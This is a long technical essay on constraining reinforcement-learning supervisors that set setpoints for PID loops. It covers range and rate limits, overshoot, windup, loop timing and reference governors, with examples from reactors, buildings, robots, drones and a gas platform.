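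On the loop that feeds water to the mill, the total absolute error was 8.3% lower than with the manually chosen gains, but the average offset from the setpoint doubled. On the loop that feeds water to the sump below the mill, the error rose by 36% and its standard deviation by 74%, because the agent had picked gains that were too aggressive and the flow oscillated. A safety check reset the gains to known good values whenever running averages of the error grew too large, but performance still worsened overall. The suspected cause is a delay in the sump loop longer than any in the training simulations, although earlier modelling of the plant had found the delay negligible. A higher-level control system supplied the sump loop's setpoints, and the loop now tracked them less accurately than before.

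A supervisor is limited by the lack of coordination between the loops below it, as well as by their poor tuning. A PID loop responds to its own error and has no information about what other loops are about to do. When the feed to a heat-producing reactor rises, the cooling should ideally rise before the temperature does, but a plain temperature loop acts only after the temperature has moved. Engineers can manually add a signal from the feed to the cooling. An agent that changes setpoints every ten minutes is too slow to coordinate the two moves, but a controller that moves both actuators together every few seconds could do it.

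The agent also observes the plant only through the loops, and a robot experiment shows how this can mislead. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) varied the gains of the controllers that turn a policy's position targets into joint torques. In simulation, reinforcement learning found working policies at every extreme of the gains, provided the researchers retuned the other training settings. On a real arm, loops with high stiffness and heavy damping were stable when they followed smooth commands. They tended to shake rapidly only when a learned policy sent new targets in response to the arm's measured motion, which closed a second feedback loop around the first.

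The same stiff, heavily damped loops had matched their simulator best when the researchers tested them without a policy, with modelling errors more than ten times smaller than at other gains. A plant engineer who checks a loop by stepping its setpoint and watching the response could therefore approve one that performs badly under a learned supervisor. Slowing the policy's decisions from 100 a second to ten cut the share of runs that ended in shaking from 21.8% to 5.0% across all the gains. This agrees with the classical advice to keep an outer loop several times slower than the inner one.

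### A reactor controlled both ways

Brandner and Lucia trained direct agents and recipe agents on the same simulated plant, a reactor that makes polymer in batches. Operators feed in monomer, the raw material, and control the temperature through the jacket and an external heat exchanger. A batch ends when 99% of the monomer has reacted. The plant has hard constraints, including one on the adiabatic temperature, which is roughly the temperature the contents would reach if cooling failed and the reaction ran to completion.

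The direct agents set the feed rate and the temperatures of the water entering the jacket and the heat exchanger. (A real plant would need further loops to produce those water temperatures, so even these agents were not quite moving valves.) The recipe agents filled in the blanks of a three-phase operating recipe with 14 numbers:

- three setpoints for the reactor temperature
- six gains for the outer temperature controller
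- five values that shape the feed and decide when one phase gives way to the next

A recipe agent chose the numbers for each phase when the batch reached it, based on the reactor's current state. PID loops did everything between those choices.

Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct agents, using 96 combinations of training settings for each of three versions of the reward, which favoured more product, shorter batches or both. They then tested the agents on 50 batches with new starting conditions. Only 58 agents finished all 50 batches within the five-hour limit, and only two of those kept constraint violations below 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two still violated constraints in 1.54% of states, about six times per batch, and took longer on average than a fixed recipe with reasonable hand-picked values.

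Nearly all the recipe agents learned a good or at least reasonable policy. The best one for each reward completed the 50 test batches without a violation and beat the fixed recipe by more than an hour on average. The recipe agents probably did better than the direct agent largely because they made fewer decisions. If six violations make up 1.54% of states, a batch has about 400 time steps. The direct agent could make a mistake at each step, whereas a recipe agent made only 14 choices.

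Fifty batches without a violation are encouraging, but they rule out only a violation rate above about 6% of batches, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to a simulated reactor that matches the one used in training, and a real reactor would differ from its model.

The recipe also gave its agents a large head start. Brandner and Lucia based the recipe's structure on the path that an economic MPC controller had followed, so the recipe agents began with the rough shape of a near-optimal batch, while the direct agents had to discover it. The experiment does not isolate the value of choosing setpoints, because the successful agents also tuned gains and shaped the feed, and Brandner and Lucia did not test an agent that chose only the three temperatures.

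An MPC controller with an exact model of the reactor was faster than every agent, and it set the same three inputs as the direct agents did, every 30 seconds. Direct control could therefore achieve the best result, but it was hard to learn by trial and error, at least with these algorithms and settings. Real plants rarely have an exact model, and MPC may take too long to compute for complex reactors, which is why Brandner and Lucia looked at recipes.

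*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a second simulation study, raises the question of whether the learned part needs to keep running. It used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine with three controls. Velocity drives the output towards its setpoint, while gain and shift mainly affect energy use and wear. The researchers trained each of three algorithms 50 times from scratch. With two of them, TD3 and DDPG, training either succeeded or failed badly, depending on the random starting point. One failed TD3 agent drove the output to 100 when the setpoint was 70.

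The best TD3 agent held gain at −1 and shift at +1 and used velocity to reach the setpoint. Gu and colleagues copied those two constants, gave velocity to a PID controller and retuned it:

| Controller | Total reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| PID on velocity, gain and shift at 0 | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 agent, controlling all three | −204.92 |
| PID on velocity, gain −1 and shift +1 | −203.46 |

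The PID controller with the learned constants matched the best agent without the risk of a bad training run. But no learned controller was left in operation, and each constant was at one end of its permitted range of −1 to 1. Trying the four combinations of extreme values by hand would have found them, and the researchers had already searched 100 combinations of gains for each PID controller. The result supports leaving the fast work to a PID loop and optimising the slow settings separately, but it is weak evidence for using reinforcement learning to optimise them. Liveline Technologies, which automates manufacturing with AI, funded the study and employs all the authors.

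### Robots and racing drones

Roboticists face the same choice on shorter timescales. A policy can command motor torques directly, or it can command positions or velocities that an inner controller tracks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study of hopping robots in which policies that commanded torque never learned to hop. It concludes more generally that no type of command is best everywhere, because performance depends on the combination of command type and inner controller.

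Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies to pick up and push a block. They tried torque commands too, but found them harder to train and unstable in simulation, and did not evaluate them systematically. The four remaining types of command all reached at least 98% success at picking in simulation. On the real arm they separated:

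| What the policy commanded | Successful picks (12 trials) | Median distance pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint velocities | 100% | 0.405 m |
| Small changes in joint position | 100% | 0.104 m |
| Small changes in the hand's position | 42% | 0.050 m |
| Velocity of the hand | 0% | 0 m |

The two unsuccessful types are the more abstract ones, which need an extra calculation to convert hand movements into joint movements. Azimi and colleagues suggest that this calculation amplified small errors in the simulated geometry. Handing more work to the layers below therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Commands for joint position also worked only after careful tuning of the inner controller, which would be familiar to plant engineers.

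Direct control has performed better in some comparisons. Azimi and colleagues cite one study in which torque commands outperformed position commands on a four-legged robot, and another in which torque policies transferred better from simulation to a two-legged robot. In both studies, the torque policies needed more training data. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that torque policies must also run at a higher rate to match position control.

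The clearest success is in drone racing, where in most systems the network chooses the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and an inner loop works out the motor commands. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network could stabilise several different quadrotors by commanding the motors itself. But *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) found that policies with an inner loop carried over to real flight more robustly than policies that set each rotor's thrust.

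In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology entered a drone with no inner loop in a race in Abu Dhabi. A small network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone beat every other AI team in the time trial and three human world champions in a knockout contest. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing the inner loop allowed faster flight because such loops behave unpredictably near saturation, when the motors are close to full power and cannot deliver what the loop commands. *SkyDreamer* (2025) argues that, for training, a motor's response is generally easier to simulate than an inner loop's behaviour. The race was not a controlled test of either argument, because the winning drone also had its own camera processing and position estimation.

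Saturation matters in plants too, since the cheapest operating point often leaves some valve or compressor near its limit. But the Delft team could tolerate crashes. Its most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, and the one that won the time trial completed five of seven. Bahnam and colleagues trace most of the first network's failures to development or hardware problems and both of the second's to an overloaded accelerometer, so the lack of an inner loop probably wasn't the cause. After a crash, the team could repair the drone, fly it round the track with a safer network and recalibrate the camera from that flight. The operators of a polymer reactor have no comparable way to recover from a failed experiment.

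## What do limits on the range and speed of setpoints guarantee?

Brandner and Lucia let an agent choose the missing numbers in a batch recipe. They reasoned that, because experts had designed both the recipe and its PID loops, operation should be safe as long as the agent's numbers stay within a range that the experts have certified. Like BCOOLER's action constraints, this limit guarantees only that the setpoint stays in range. The plant may not, because a temperature can leave the range even when its setpoint stays inside it.

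### Kinds of limit

Suppose the process downstream of the heated tank now needs water at about 70 °C, and engineers let a learned controller adjust the setpoint. They could limit it in several ways:

| Limit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | The setpoint must lie between two fixed values | 65 to 75 °C |
| State-dependent range limit | The two values vary with conditions | At most 70 °C while the inflow is below 5 °C |
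| Step limit (a rate limit per decision) | The setpoint may move only so far at each decision | 1 °C per decision |
| Rate limit per minute | The setpoint may move only so fast | 0.2 °C per minute |
| Minimum on/off time | A machine must stay on, or off, for a set time after switching | Two hours for a chiller |

A step limit caps the speed of setpoint changes only if the time between decisions is also fixed. A limit of 1 °C per decision, with one decision every ten minutes, allows 6 °C an hour. If someone later shortens the interval to ten seconds, the same limit allows 6 °C a minute.

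State-dependent limits are reliable only if the measurements they use are accurate. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a formula from research on comfort in buildings for the neutral indoor temperature, $0.31\,T_{rm} + 17.8$ °C, where $T_{rm}$ is an average of recent outdoor temperatures. A designer could centre a room's permitted range on that value, which is 20.9 °C for an outdoor average of 10 °C and 24.0 °C for an average of 20 °C. But an outdoor sensor stuck at 40 °C would move the centre to 30.2 °C, and the limit would then allow setpoints that a fixed range would block.

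Minimum on/off times protect machines from wear. If a chiller must stay on for two hours after starting and off for two hours after stopping, it can start at most six times a day. The rule also makes mistakes last longer. If a controller stops the chiller ten minutes before the load rises, the chiller can't restart until 110 minutes after the rise.

Rate limits have a similar drawback, since they slow the correction of a bad setpoint as much as the move that caused it. At 0.2 °C a minute, a setpoint that has wrongly reached 75 °C takes 50 minutes to return to 65 °C. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)*, the documentation for a standard industrial controller, describes separate limits for increases and decreases. If a plant has a safe direction, engineers can allow faster moves that way.

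### Limits that the learned controller may bypass

Standard PID software usually has these limits built in, but they may apply only to setpoints that an operator types in. Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual* describes a PID block that rejects setpoints outside its high and low limits. But when the setpoint comes from another controller or program, as a learned controller's normally would, those limits apply only if an engineer selects the option "Obey SP Limits if Cas or RCas".

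Rate limits have the same gap. The device manual *Pr 5350* states that rate limiting in control blocks works only in automatic mode, which excludes remote setpoints. In *How do you ramp when in RCAS?*, a thread on Emerson's user forum, a user found that the setpoint ramp in Emerson's DeltaV system did not work for remote setpoints. A reply explains that DeltaV also bypasses the ramp for cascade setpoints, and advises ramping the setpoint in the program that sends it, which here would be the learned controller's software.

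Other products behave differently. For example, the function block in *SV variation rate & high/low limiter* also checks the setpoint's rate of change in cascade mode, at every control cycle. An engineer can test whether a particular plant limits the learned controller's setpoints by sending an out-of-range setpoint along the same route, with the equipment in a safe state, and checking which setpoint reaches the loop.

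### Why the temperature can leave the range

Many loops overshoot when their setpoint changes. For the simplest kind of loop that can do so, a linear second-order loop, the overshoot depends only on the damping ratio $\zeta$. With $\zeta$ at 1 the loop doesn't overshoot at all, and with $\zeta$ at 0 it oscillates forever. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* derive the overshoot as a fraction of the step:

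$$a = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

With $\zeta = 0.5$, $a$ is 0.163, or 16.3%. Suppose the tank's loop behaves this way and a range limit keeps the setpoint between 65 and 75 °C. If the setpoint moves from 70 to 75 °C, the water overshoots the new setpoint by 16.3% of 5 °C and peaks at 75.8 °C. If the setpoint moves from 65 to 75 °C, the water peaks at 76.6 °C.

Repeated changes can do worse. At the top of a swing the temperature is momentarily at rest, so a new setpoint at that moment starts a fresh step from wherever the temperature happens to be. Measure distances from 70 °C in units of 5 °C, and let the temperature be at an extreme a distance $D$ from the centre. If the setpoint now jumps to the opposite edge, the loop has to cover $1 + D$ and overshoots by $a(1+D)$. The next extreme is therefore $1 + a(1+D)$ from the centre, on the other side. If the controller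 keeps switching at every extreme, the swings approach the size at which the two distances are equal:

$$D = 1 + a(1+D) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{1+a}{1-a}$$

For $a = 0.163$ this gives 1.39, which corresponds to just over 6.9 °C. The first three extremes are 75.8, 63.2 and 76.9 °C, so the third is already close to the limiting value.

If this loop starts at rest at 70 °C, no other sequence of setpoints within the range can push it further from that temperature. *Norms of Signals*, from a textbook on the mathematics of control, proves that the largest peak a bounded input can produce equals the sum of all the rises and falls in the loop's response to a single step (its total variation). Here the response rises by $1+a$, falls by $a+a^2$, rises by $a^2+a^3$ and so on, which adds up to the same $(1+a)/(1-a)$. The sum is finite only if the loop is stable, so a range limit on the setpoint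 does not bound the temperature of an unstable loop.

The worst case grows quickly as damping falls:

| Setpoint movement within 65–75 °C | First-order loop | $\zeta = 0.5$ | $\zeta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from 70 to 75 °C | Never above 75 °C | 75.8 °C | 77.6 °C |
| One step from 65 to 75 °C | Never above 75 °C | 76.6 °C | 80.3 °C |
| Worst-timed switching | Never above 75 °C | 76.9 °C | 86.1 °C |

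A first-order loop stays in range because its temperature always moves directly towards the setpoint. When the water is at 75 °C, the highest setpoint allowed, it can only stay there or cool. Brandner and Lucia's reasoning would hold for a loop like this, at least for the variable it controls and when there are no disturbances.

A trained policy is unlikely to be optimized for the worst timing, but it could produce it by accident. A policy that lowers the setpoint when the water is too hot and raises it when too cold will tend to reverse near the extremes. Similarly, the stiff robot arms followed smooth commands well but shook under a policy that responded to their motion.

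Testing a loop with single steps may not reveal how high it can peak. *Norms of Signals* compares two controllers for the same plant. Their peaks after a single step are about the same, but with the worst input in a fixed range, one peaks almost three times as high as the other. Tests with sine waves can also miss large peaks. The same textbook describes a filter circuit that doesn't amplify a sine wave of any frequency, but an input within the permitted voltage range can still make it clip.

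An engineer who knows the worst-case factor can narrow the setpoint range to allow for it. If the water must stay within 5 °C of 70 °C and the factor is 1.39, the setpoint may range only 3.6 °C either way, from 66.4 to 73.6 °C. ("How much benefit do the limits give up?" covers the benefit lost to such margins.) However, the formula for $a$ is exact only for the idealised loop. A loop with integral action often overshoots more than its damping ratio suggests, and the margin does not allow for disturbances. If the setpoint stays at 73.6 °C and the inflow suddenly warms, the water can still pass 75 °C.

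### Setpoints that are safe only one at a time

A boiler can supply 100 tonnes of steam an hour to two production units. Either unit can safely use 60 t/h while the other uses 40 t/h or less, so engineers give each steam setpoint an upper limit of 60 t/h. A learned controller can set both to 60 t/h without breaking either limit, but the total is then 20 t/h more than the boiler can produce. The steam pressure falls, and both units' flow controllers open their valves further, but the boiler can't supply any more steam.

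Limits of 50 t/h each would prevent this, but they would also stop one unit from using 60 t/h when the other is idle. A state-dependent limit that lets each unit use whatever the other leaves would avoid that restriction, but it can still fail if the software checks the units separately. With both at 40 t/h, each has a limit of 60 t/h, and if both setpoints rise to that limit in the same cycle, the total is again 120 t/h. The software has to check the two requested setpoints together.

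Even a correct check on the sum applies only to the setpoints. Suppose unit A is using 60 t/h and unit B 40 t/h, and the controller swaps them. The setpoints add up to 100 t/h before and after. But if A's steam use responds with a time constant of ten minutes and B's with one of two minutes, B takes up its new share faster than A gives up its old one. The total after $t$ minutes is

$$100 + 20\left(e^{-t/10} - e^{-t/2}\right),$$

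which peaks at nearly 111 t/h after four minutes. To prevent this, the controller could lower A's setpoint, wait until the measured flow has fallen, and only then raise B's.

### Setpoints that the plant cannot reach

A setpoint can be within its range and still be unreachable because an actuator is saturated. For example, a range limit based on normal operation doesn't account for a day so cold that the heater can't reach the setpoint even at full power.

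In the earlier heated tank example, the PID loop has a gain of 10 percentage points of power per degree and an integral time of ten minutes. On a cold day, full power heats the water only to 72 °C, but the learned controller sets the setpoint to 75 °C, which is within its range limit. The error stays at 3 °C, so the integral term grows by 3 points a minute. If the loop's calculated power starts at 100%, it reaches 280% after an hour.

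The learned controller then lowers the setpoint to 70 °C. The water is now 2 °C too warm, so the heater should reduce its power at once. The proportional term falls by 50 points, but the requested power is still 230%, and the integral term falls by only 2 points a minute. The heater therefore runs at full power for another 65 minutes. The setpoint stays within its range limit throughout this windup.

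Most industrial controllers have some protection against windup. The method that Skogestad (2023) recommends, called tracking, compares the power that the controller calculates with the power that the heater delivers, and feeds the difference back into the integral term. If the heater is stuck at $u_{\max}$ with a steady error $e$, the calculated power $u$ settles at

$$u - u_{\max} = K_p\,\frac{T_t}{T_i}\,e,$$

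where $T_t$ is a tracking time that the engineer chooses. With $T_t$ equal to the integral time, the calculated power in the example settles at 130%. When the setpoint drops to 70 °C it falls immediately to 80%, and the heater eases off. A shorter tracking time brings the heater out of saturation sooner, but if it is too short, measurement noise can do so when the plant still needs full power.

Skogestad notes that a selector or a user-set limit on a controller's output can cause windup, just as saturation can, because the controller then calculates a value that never takes effect. A range limit on a setpoint is one such limit, since the setpoint is the supervisor's output. If the supervisor keeps a running sum of past errors, that sum can grow while the limit holds the setpoint at 75 °C, and the setpoint may then stay there long after it should have come down. A learned controller that outputs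 increments has the same weakness if its software adds up the requested increments instead of the ones that took effect.

Skogestad lists keeping actuators out of saturation as one of the supervisory layer's tasks. An engineer could do this with a state-dependent limit that blocks any increase in the tank's setpoint while the heater is above, say, 95% power. The limit requires a reading of the heater's power, which the learned controller may not otherwise receive.

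### What a rate limit adds

A loop always lags behind a moving setpoint. For a first-order loop with time constant $\tau$, the temperature $y$ follows the setpoint $r$ according to

$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt} = r - y.$$

If the setpoint rises steadily at a rate $\rho$, starting with the loop at rest, the solution is

$$r - y = \rho\tau\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

The exponential term decays, leaving a steady lag of $\rho\tau$. With a ramp of 0.2 °C a minute and a time constant of ten minutes, the water lags the setpoint by 2 °C. When the setpoint stops at 75 °C after its 50-minute climb from 65 °C, the water is at about 73 °C and takes about ten more minutes to cover most of the remaining 2 °C.

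The same equation shows that limiting the setpoint's rate of change to $\rho$ keeps the gap between setpoint and temperature from exceeding $\rho\tau$, whatever setpoints the learned controller chooses. The temperature also changes no faster than $\rho$, because its rate of change equals the gap divided by $\tau$. This matters for equipment that sudden heating can crack. For an oscillating loop, the bound on the temperature's rate of change is looser by the same factor as before. With $\zeta = 0.5$ and a setpoint limited to 0.2 °C a minute, the water temperature can change at up to 0.28 °C a minute.

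A rate limit also protects the actuator. A setpoint jump from 65 to 75 °C immediately increases the proportional term's demand for heater power by 100 points, whereas a gap of 2 °C increases it by only 20. The rate limit reduces overshoot too. A loop with $\zeta = 0.5$ that peaks about 36 minutes after a step reaches 76.6 °C when the setpoint jumps from 65 to 75 °C, but only about 75.6 °C when the setpoint climbs at 0.2 °C a minute. For the two controllers that *Norms of Signals* compares, limiting the input's speed as well as its range makes the two worst cases similar again.

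However, a rate limit doesn't restrict where the setpoint ends up. Without a range limit, a setpoint moving at 0.2 °C a minute could climb 12 °C in an hour and keep going. The slow climb does give people and other safeguards time to detect it.

### How slow should the supervisor be?

The lag is also the reason to make the supervisor slower than the loop it directs. After a setpoint change, a first-order loop has covered 63.2% of the distance after one time constant, 86.5% after two, 95% after three and 98.2% after four. This is why Skogestad's recommended ratio of 4 to 10 starts at 4. *Five Rules*, a handout for engineers from Washington University in St. Louis, recommends a ratio of at least five to keep the loops "from fighting among themselves".

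Consider a supervisor that decides every ten minutes above a loop with a ten-minute time constant. At each decision it has seen only 63% of what its previous change will eventually do. If it treats the missing 37% as an error that still needs correcting, it corrects for it twice. For the simple pair of loops described earlier, with time constants $\tau_1$ (outer) and $\tau_2$ (inner), the damping ratio works out as

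$$\zeta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tau_1/\tau_2}.$$

A ratio of four gives $\zeta = 1$ and no overshoot, while a ratio of one, where the supervisor is as fast as its loop, gives $\zeta = 0.5$ and the 16.3% overshoot of the tank example. Real loops also contain delays, which increase the overshoot. Skogestad reports that layers typically start to interact and resonate at ratios of three or less.

The ratio can change even if nobody retunes the controllers. If a fouled heater or a worn valve loses half its effect, the inner loop becomes about half as fast, and a ratio of 5 falls to 2.5. This is one reason to start with a ratio of 10.

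A learned controller can in principle act sooner, because it can learn to wait for delayed effects, but its timing will be wrong if the loop later slows down. In buildings, the separation often does little harm. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that room temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly enough to leave several minutes for calculation between decisions.

### How a rate limit can cause oscillation

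A rate limit delays commands, and delay in a feedback loop promotes oscillation, even though engineers usually add rate limits to steady a system. Suppose a supervisor responds to a plant measurement by moving a setpoint in a sine wave of ±5 °C once an hour. Following that wave exactly would require rates of up to 0.52 °C a minute. With a limit of 0.2 °C a minute, the setpoint that reaches the loop rises 6 °C over half an hour and falls 6 °C over the next, so the swing shrinks from ±5 °C to ±3 °C.

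The limited setpoint also arrives late. It keeps climbing until it meets the requested setpoint, which by then is already on its way down. For a wave this much too fast for the limit, the delay as a fraction of a cycle is

$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{3}{5}\right) \approx 53^\circ,$$

or nearly nine minutes out of sixty. Engineers measure a loop's tolerance for delay in the same units and call it the phase margin. A loop with a margin of 45° will oscillate if something adds 45° of delay and changes nothing else.

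That figure comes from a fighter aircraft. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, write that the flight control system of an aerodynamically unstable fighter such as the JAS 39 Gripen typically provides a phase margin of 45°. The software limited the rate of the commands to the control surfaces to keep the hydraulic machinery below its own speed limit. When active, this limit delayed the commands, which drastically reduced the phase margin and raised the risk of pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive too late and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. Such oscillations caused accidents to the Gripen and the American YF-22 in the 1990s.

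The limit is far less dangerous for a tank of water than for an unstable aircraft. It delays each swing but also shrinks it, and in a naturally stable plant the smaller swing offsets some of the harm from the delay. The danger is greater when the supervisor keeps adding corrections while it waits for a response, like a pilot who pulls harder because the aircraft seems not to react.

Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson developed a way to compensate for the limiter's delay. With a learned controller, a simpler option is to let it choose only moves that the limit allows. BCOOLER's list of candidates contained only such moves, so its step limit never altered a decision after it was made. If a separate limiter sits between the learned controller and the loop, designers can include the limiter in training and give the controller both the setpoint it requested and the one that took effect.

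### Bounded setpoints on a gas platform

*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, June 2026) tests bounded setpoints in a simulated plant whose dangerous variables have no setpoints. The plant is an offshore platform that uses a membrane to separate carbon dioxide from natural gas. One set of compressors exports the treated gas, and others put the rest back underground. The compressors share pipes, so a change in one affects the others.

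At each decision, the agent could adjust five setpoints: four pressures and the flow of gas that bypasses the membrane. Each adjustment was limited in size. PI loops tracked the setpoints, and the agent could not override the loops that protect the compressors from surge, a damaging reversal of flow. The compressors also had temperature limits, because gas heats up as it is compressed, but no setpoint controlled those temperatures directly. Instead, a penalty in the reward discouraged the agent from exceeding the limits.

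The researchers tested the agent by suddenly increasing the flow of gas into the plant by 20 kg a second. They compared it with the same PI loops on fixed setpoints and with a nonlinear MPC controller that adjusted the same five setpoints as the agent. The agent's total tracking error was about 54% lower than with fixed setpoints and within 4–5% of the MPC controller's. Its adjustments were also gentler, and the sum of its squared adjustments was about 57% smaller than the MPC controller's.

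The agent did worse on temperature, however. It caused 80–90% more temperature violations than the MPC controller, and their total size was about 40% larger. It also caused more violations than leaving the setpoints fixed.

Torraca Neto and colleagues attribute the violations to using penalties instead of firm limits. That explains why violations were possible, but it can't fully explain why the agent had more than the MPC controller, which used the same objective. Details of the training suggest other causes.

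Each training episode lasted 300 seconds, but the disturbance in the test came at 400 seconds. If training followed the same schedule, the disturbance never occurred during training. Time was also one of the agent's 28 inputs, so by 400 seconds that input was larger than any value in training. The MPC controller did not need prior exposure to the disturbance, because it predicted the effect of its moves from the plant's current condition each time.

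The agent also had no direct reading of the outlet temperature of the third carbon dioxide compression stage, where violations were especially frequent, though it had one for the fourth stage. And if the agent made a decision at every 0.1-second step of the simulation, as the step counts suggest, its discount factor of 0.99 gave a violation one minute ahead only about 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one. Training would then have done little to discourage pressures that slowly overheat a compressor.

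Torraca Neto and colleagues tested few disturbances on a simplified model and described a single training run, so the percentages may not carry over to a real platform. But the failure doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because small, smooth changes to pressure setpoints can add up to an operating point at which a compressor overheats, and a limit on each change doesn't prevent that. The researchers conclude that practical use would need hard enforcement of the constraints or a mechanism that corrects unsafe actions. For a temperature with no setpoint of its own, either one requires predicting how hot the gas will get.

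## Can each setpoint be checked against a model before it is used?

BCOOLER checked its candidate setpoints against predictions, but sometimes none passed. Control engineers have an older device for such checks, the reference governor, which comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, an acceptable setpoint will always remain.

### The reference governor

A reference governor is a small program that sits between the source of a setpoint, which control theorists call a reference, and the loop that tracks it. The survey *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) describes it as an add-on for engineers who want to keep an existing controller. The governor does not alter the loop, and it changes the setpoint only when a model predicts that the requested one would violate an operating constraint.

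At step $k$, let $r(k)$ be the setpoint that the learned controller requests and $v(k-1)$ the one already in force. The governor sends the loop

$$v(k) = v(k-1) + \kappa\,[\,r(k) - v(k-1)\,],$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which the model predicts no violation if the loop holds $v(k)$ from now on. With $\kappa = 1$ the request passes unchanged, and with $\kappa = 0$ the old setpoint stays.

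Suppose the heated tank is at rest at 70 °C, its water must not exceed 80 °C, and its loop overshoots by 16.3%. The learned controller requests 79 °C. That is below the limit, but the water would peak at $70 + 1.163 \times 9 \approx 80.5$ °C. The governor needs

$$70 + 1.163\,(v - 70) \le 80,$$

which gives $v \approx 78.6$ °C and $\kappa \approx 8.6/9 \approx 0.955$.

At the next decision the governor repeats the calculation. The water is now on course to peak at exactly 80 °C, so any further increase in the setpoint would take it over the limit, and $\kappa$ is 0. $\kappa$ stays at 0 until the peak, which comes about 36 minutes after the step if the loop is as slow as the one in the earlier rate-limit example. From then on a setpoint of 79 °C is safe, because the water is already above that and falling. The governor then applies the requested setpoint in full, after holding it only 0.4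 °C lower in the meantime.

A fixed range limit would have restricted the learned controller more than the governor does. To keep this loop's water between 60 and 80 °C however badly the setpoint changes are timed, the setpoint range would have to end at 77.2 °C, so the controller could never have set 79 °C. The governor can allow higher setpoints because it takes into account the water's current temperature and whether it is rising or falling.

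Finding $\kappa$ takes little computing. The governor can test the midpoint between the old setpoint and the request, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the answer, and so on. Ten tests narrow a gap of 9 °C to less than 0.01 °C.

With several setpoints, a single $\kappa$ scales all the moves together, which can block them all. Suppose the learned controller's output would again swap the steam setpoints of the boiler's two units, A at 60 t/h and B at 40 t/h. Any fraction of the swap would temporarily push total steam flow above the boiler's 100 t/h limit, so $\kappa$ stays at 0 and the swap never begins. A variant called the command governor sets each setpoint separately, as close to the learned controller's value as the constraints allow. It could cut A to 40 t/h at once and raise B only to 44 t/h, then raise B further as A's flow falls. But it must solve a small optimisation problem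 at every step.

*Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) places a governor below a program that keeps searching for setpoints with lower objective values. The program's position is close to that of a learned controller. It picks only setpoints that are safe once the plant has settled, and the governor handles violations while the plant is settling.

### Why a safe choice always remains

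Whether a setpoint is safe depends on the state of the plant when the loop receives it. For the tank, the state includes the temperature, how fast it is changing and the loop's accumulated integral. The governor therefore works with pairs of a setpoint $v$ and a state $x$, and the safe pairs form the set

$$O_\infty = \{(v,x) : \hat{y}(k \mid v,x) \in Y \text{ for all } k \ge 0\}.$$

Here $\hat{y}(k \mid v,x)$ is the constrained measurement the model predicts $k$ steps ahead if the loop holds $v$, and $Y$ is the range the constraint permits. A setpoint of 79 °C is outside the set when the water is at rest at 70 °C, but inside it when the water is at the top of its swing at 80 °C.

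If the current pair of state and setpoint is in the set, the whole predicted path is free of violations. One step later, the plant has moved along that path and the rest of it is still free of violations, so the new state with the same setpoint is also in the set. The same argument applies at every later step, so a governor that starts with a safe setpoint can always keep its current one by choosing $\kappa = 0$. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

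A computer can't check infinitely many future steps, so the governor usually requires that the plant would settle at least a small margin $\varepsilon$ inside the limit. A stable loop settles close to its final value within a finite time, and the governor only has to check up to that point. The margin also rules out any setpoint that would leave the plant resting exactly on a limit.

For a linear model with upper and lower limits, engineers can compute the set in advance as a list of inequalities. For a nonlinear plant, the governor may have to simulate each candidate setpoint during operation. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) describes how to spread those simulations over many processors.

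The proof assumes that the loop below is stable, that the model describes it correctly, that the plant's state is known or estimated with a known maximum error, and that disturbances stay within a known bound. Engineers can allow for these disturbances by tightening the limit. If disturbances can raise the tank's water temperature by up to 1 °C, the governor must use a limit of 79 °C instead of 80 °C. It then allows a setpoint of only 77.7 °C at first, and because of the margin $\varepsilon$ the setpoint never quite reaches 79 °C.

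An error in the model is harder to deal with, because nobody knows its size. If the loop's damping ratio has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, its overshoot is 25.4%, and the setpoint of 78.6 °C that the governor allowed makes the water peak at 80.8 °C.

A deliberately pessimistic model isn't always safe either. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a related safety check on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in a corridor, varying both the tyres' real grip and the grip that the check assumed. All the trials succeeded when the assumed grip was correct. At a real grip of 0.92, violations occurred in 43% of trials when the check assumed 0.20 too much grip and in 40% when it assumed 0.20 too little. The optimistic check intervened too late, while the pessimistic one intervened so often, and with such cautious commands, that its own corrections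 could take the vehicle out of the corridor. A heated tank tolerates such errors better than a car at the limit of its grip, but a chemical reactor that needs prompt cooling may not.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter makes a similar check but allows for later corrections. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the learned controller proposes an input, such as a valve position or a setpoint. The filter searches for a plan that starts with that input, satisfies every constraint and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe. If it finds one, it passes the input to the plant unchanged. Otherwise it changes the input until such a plan exists.

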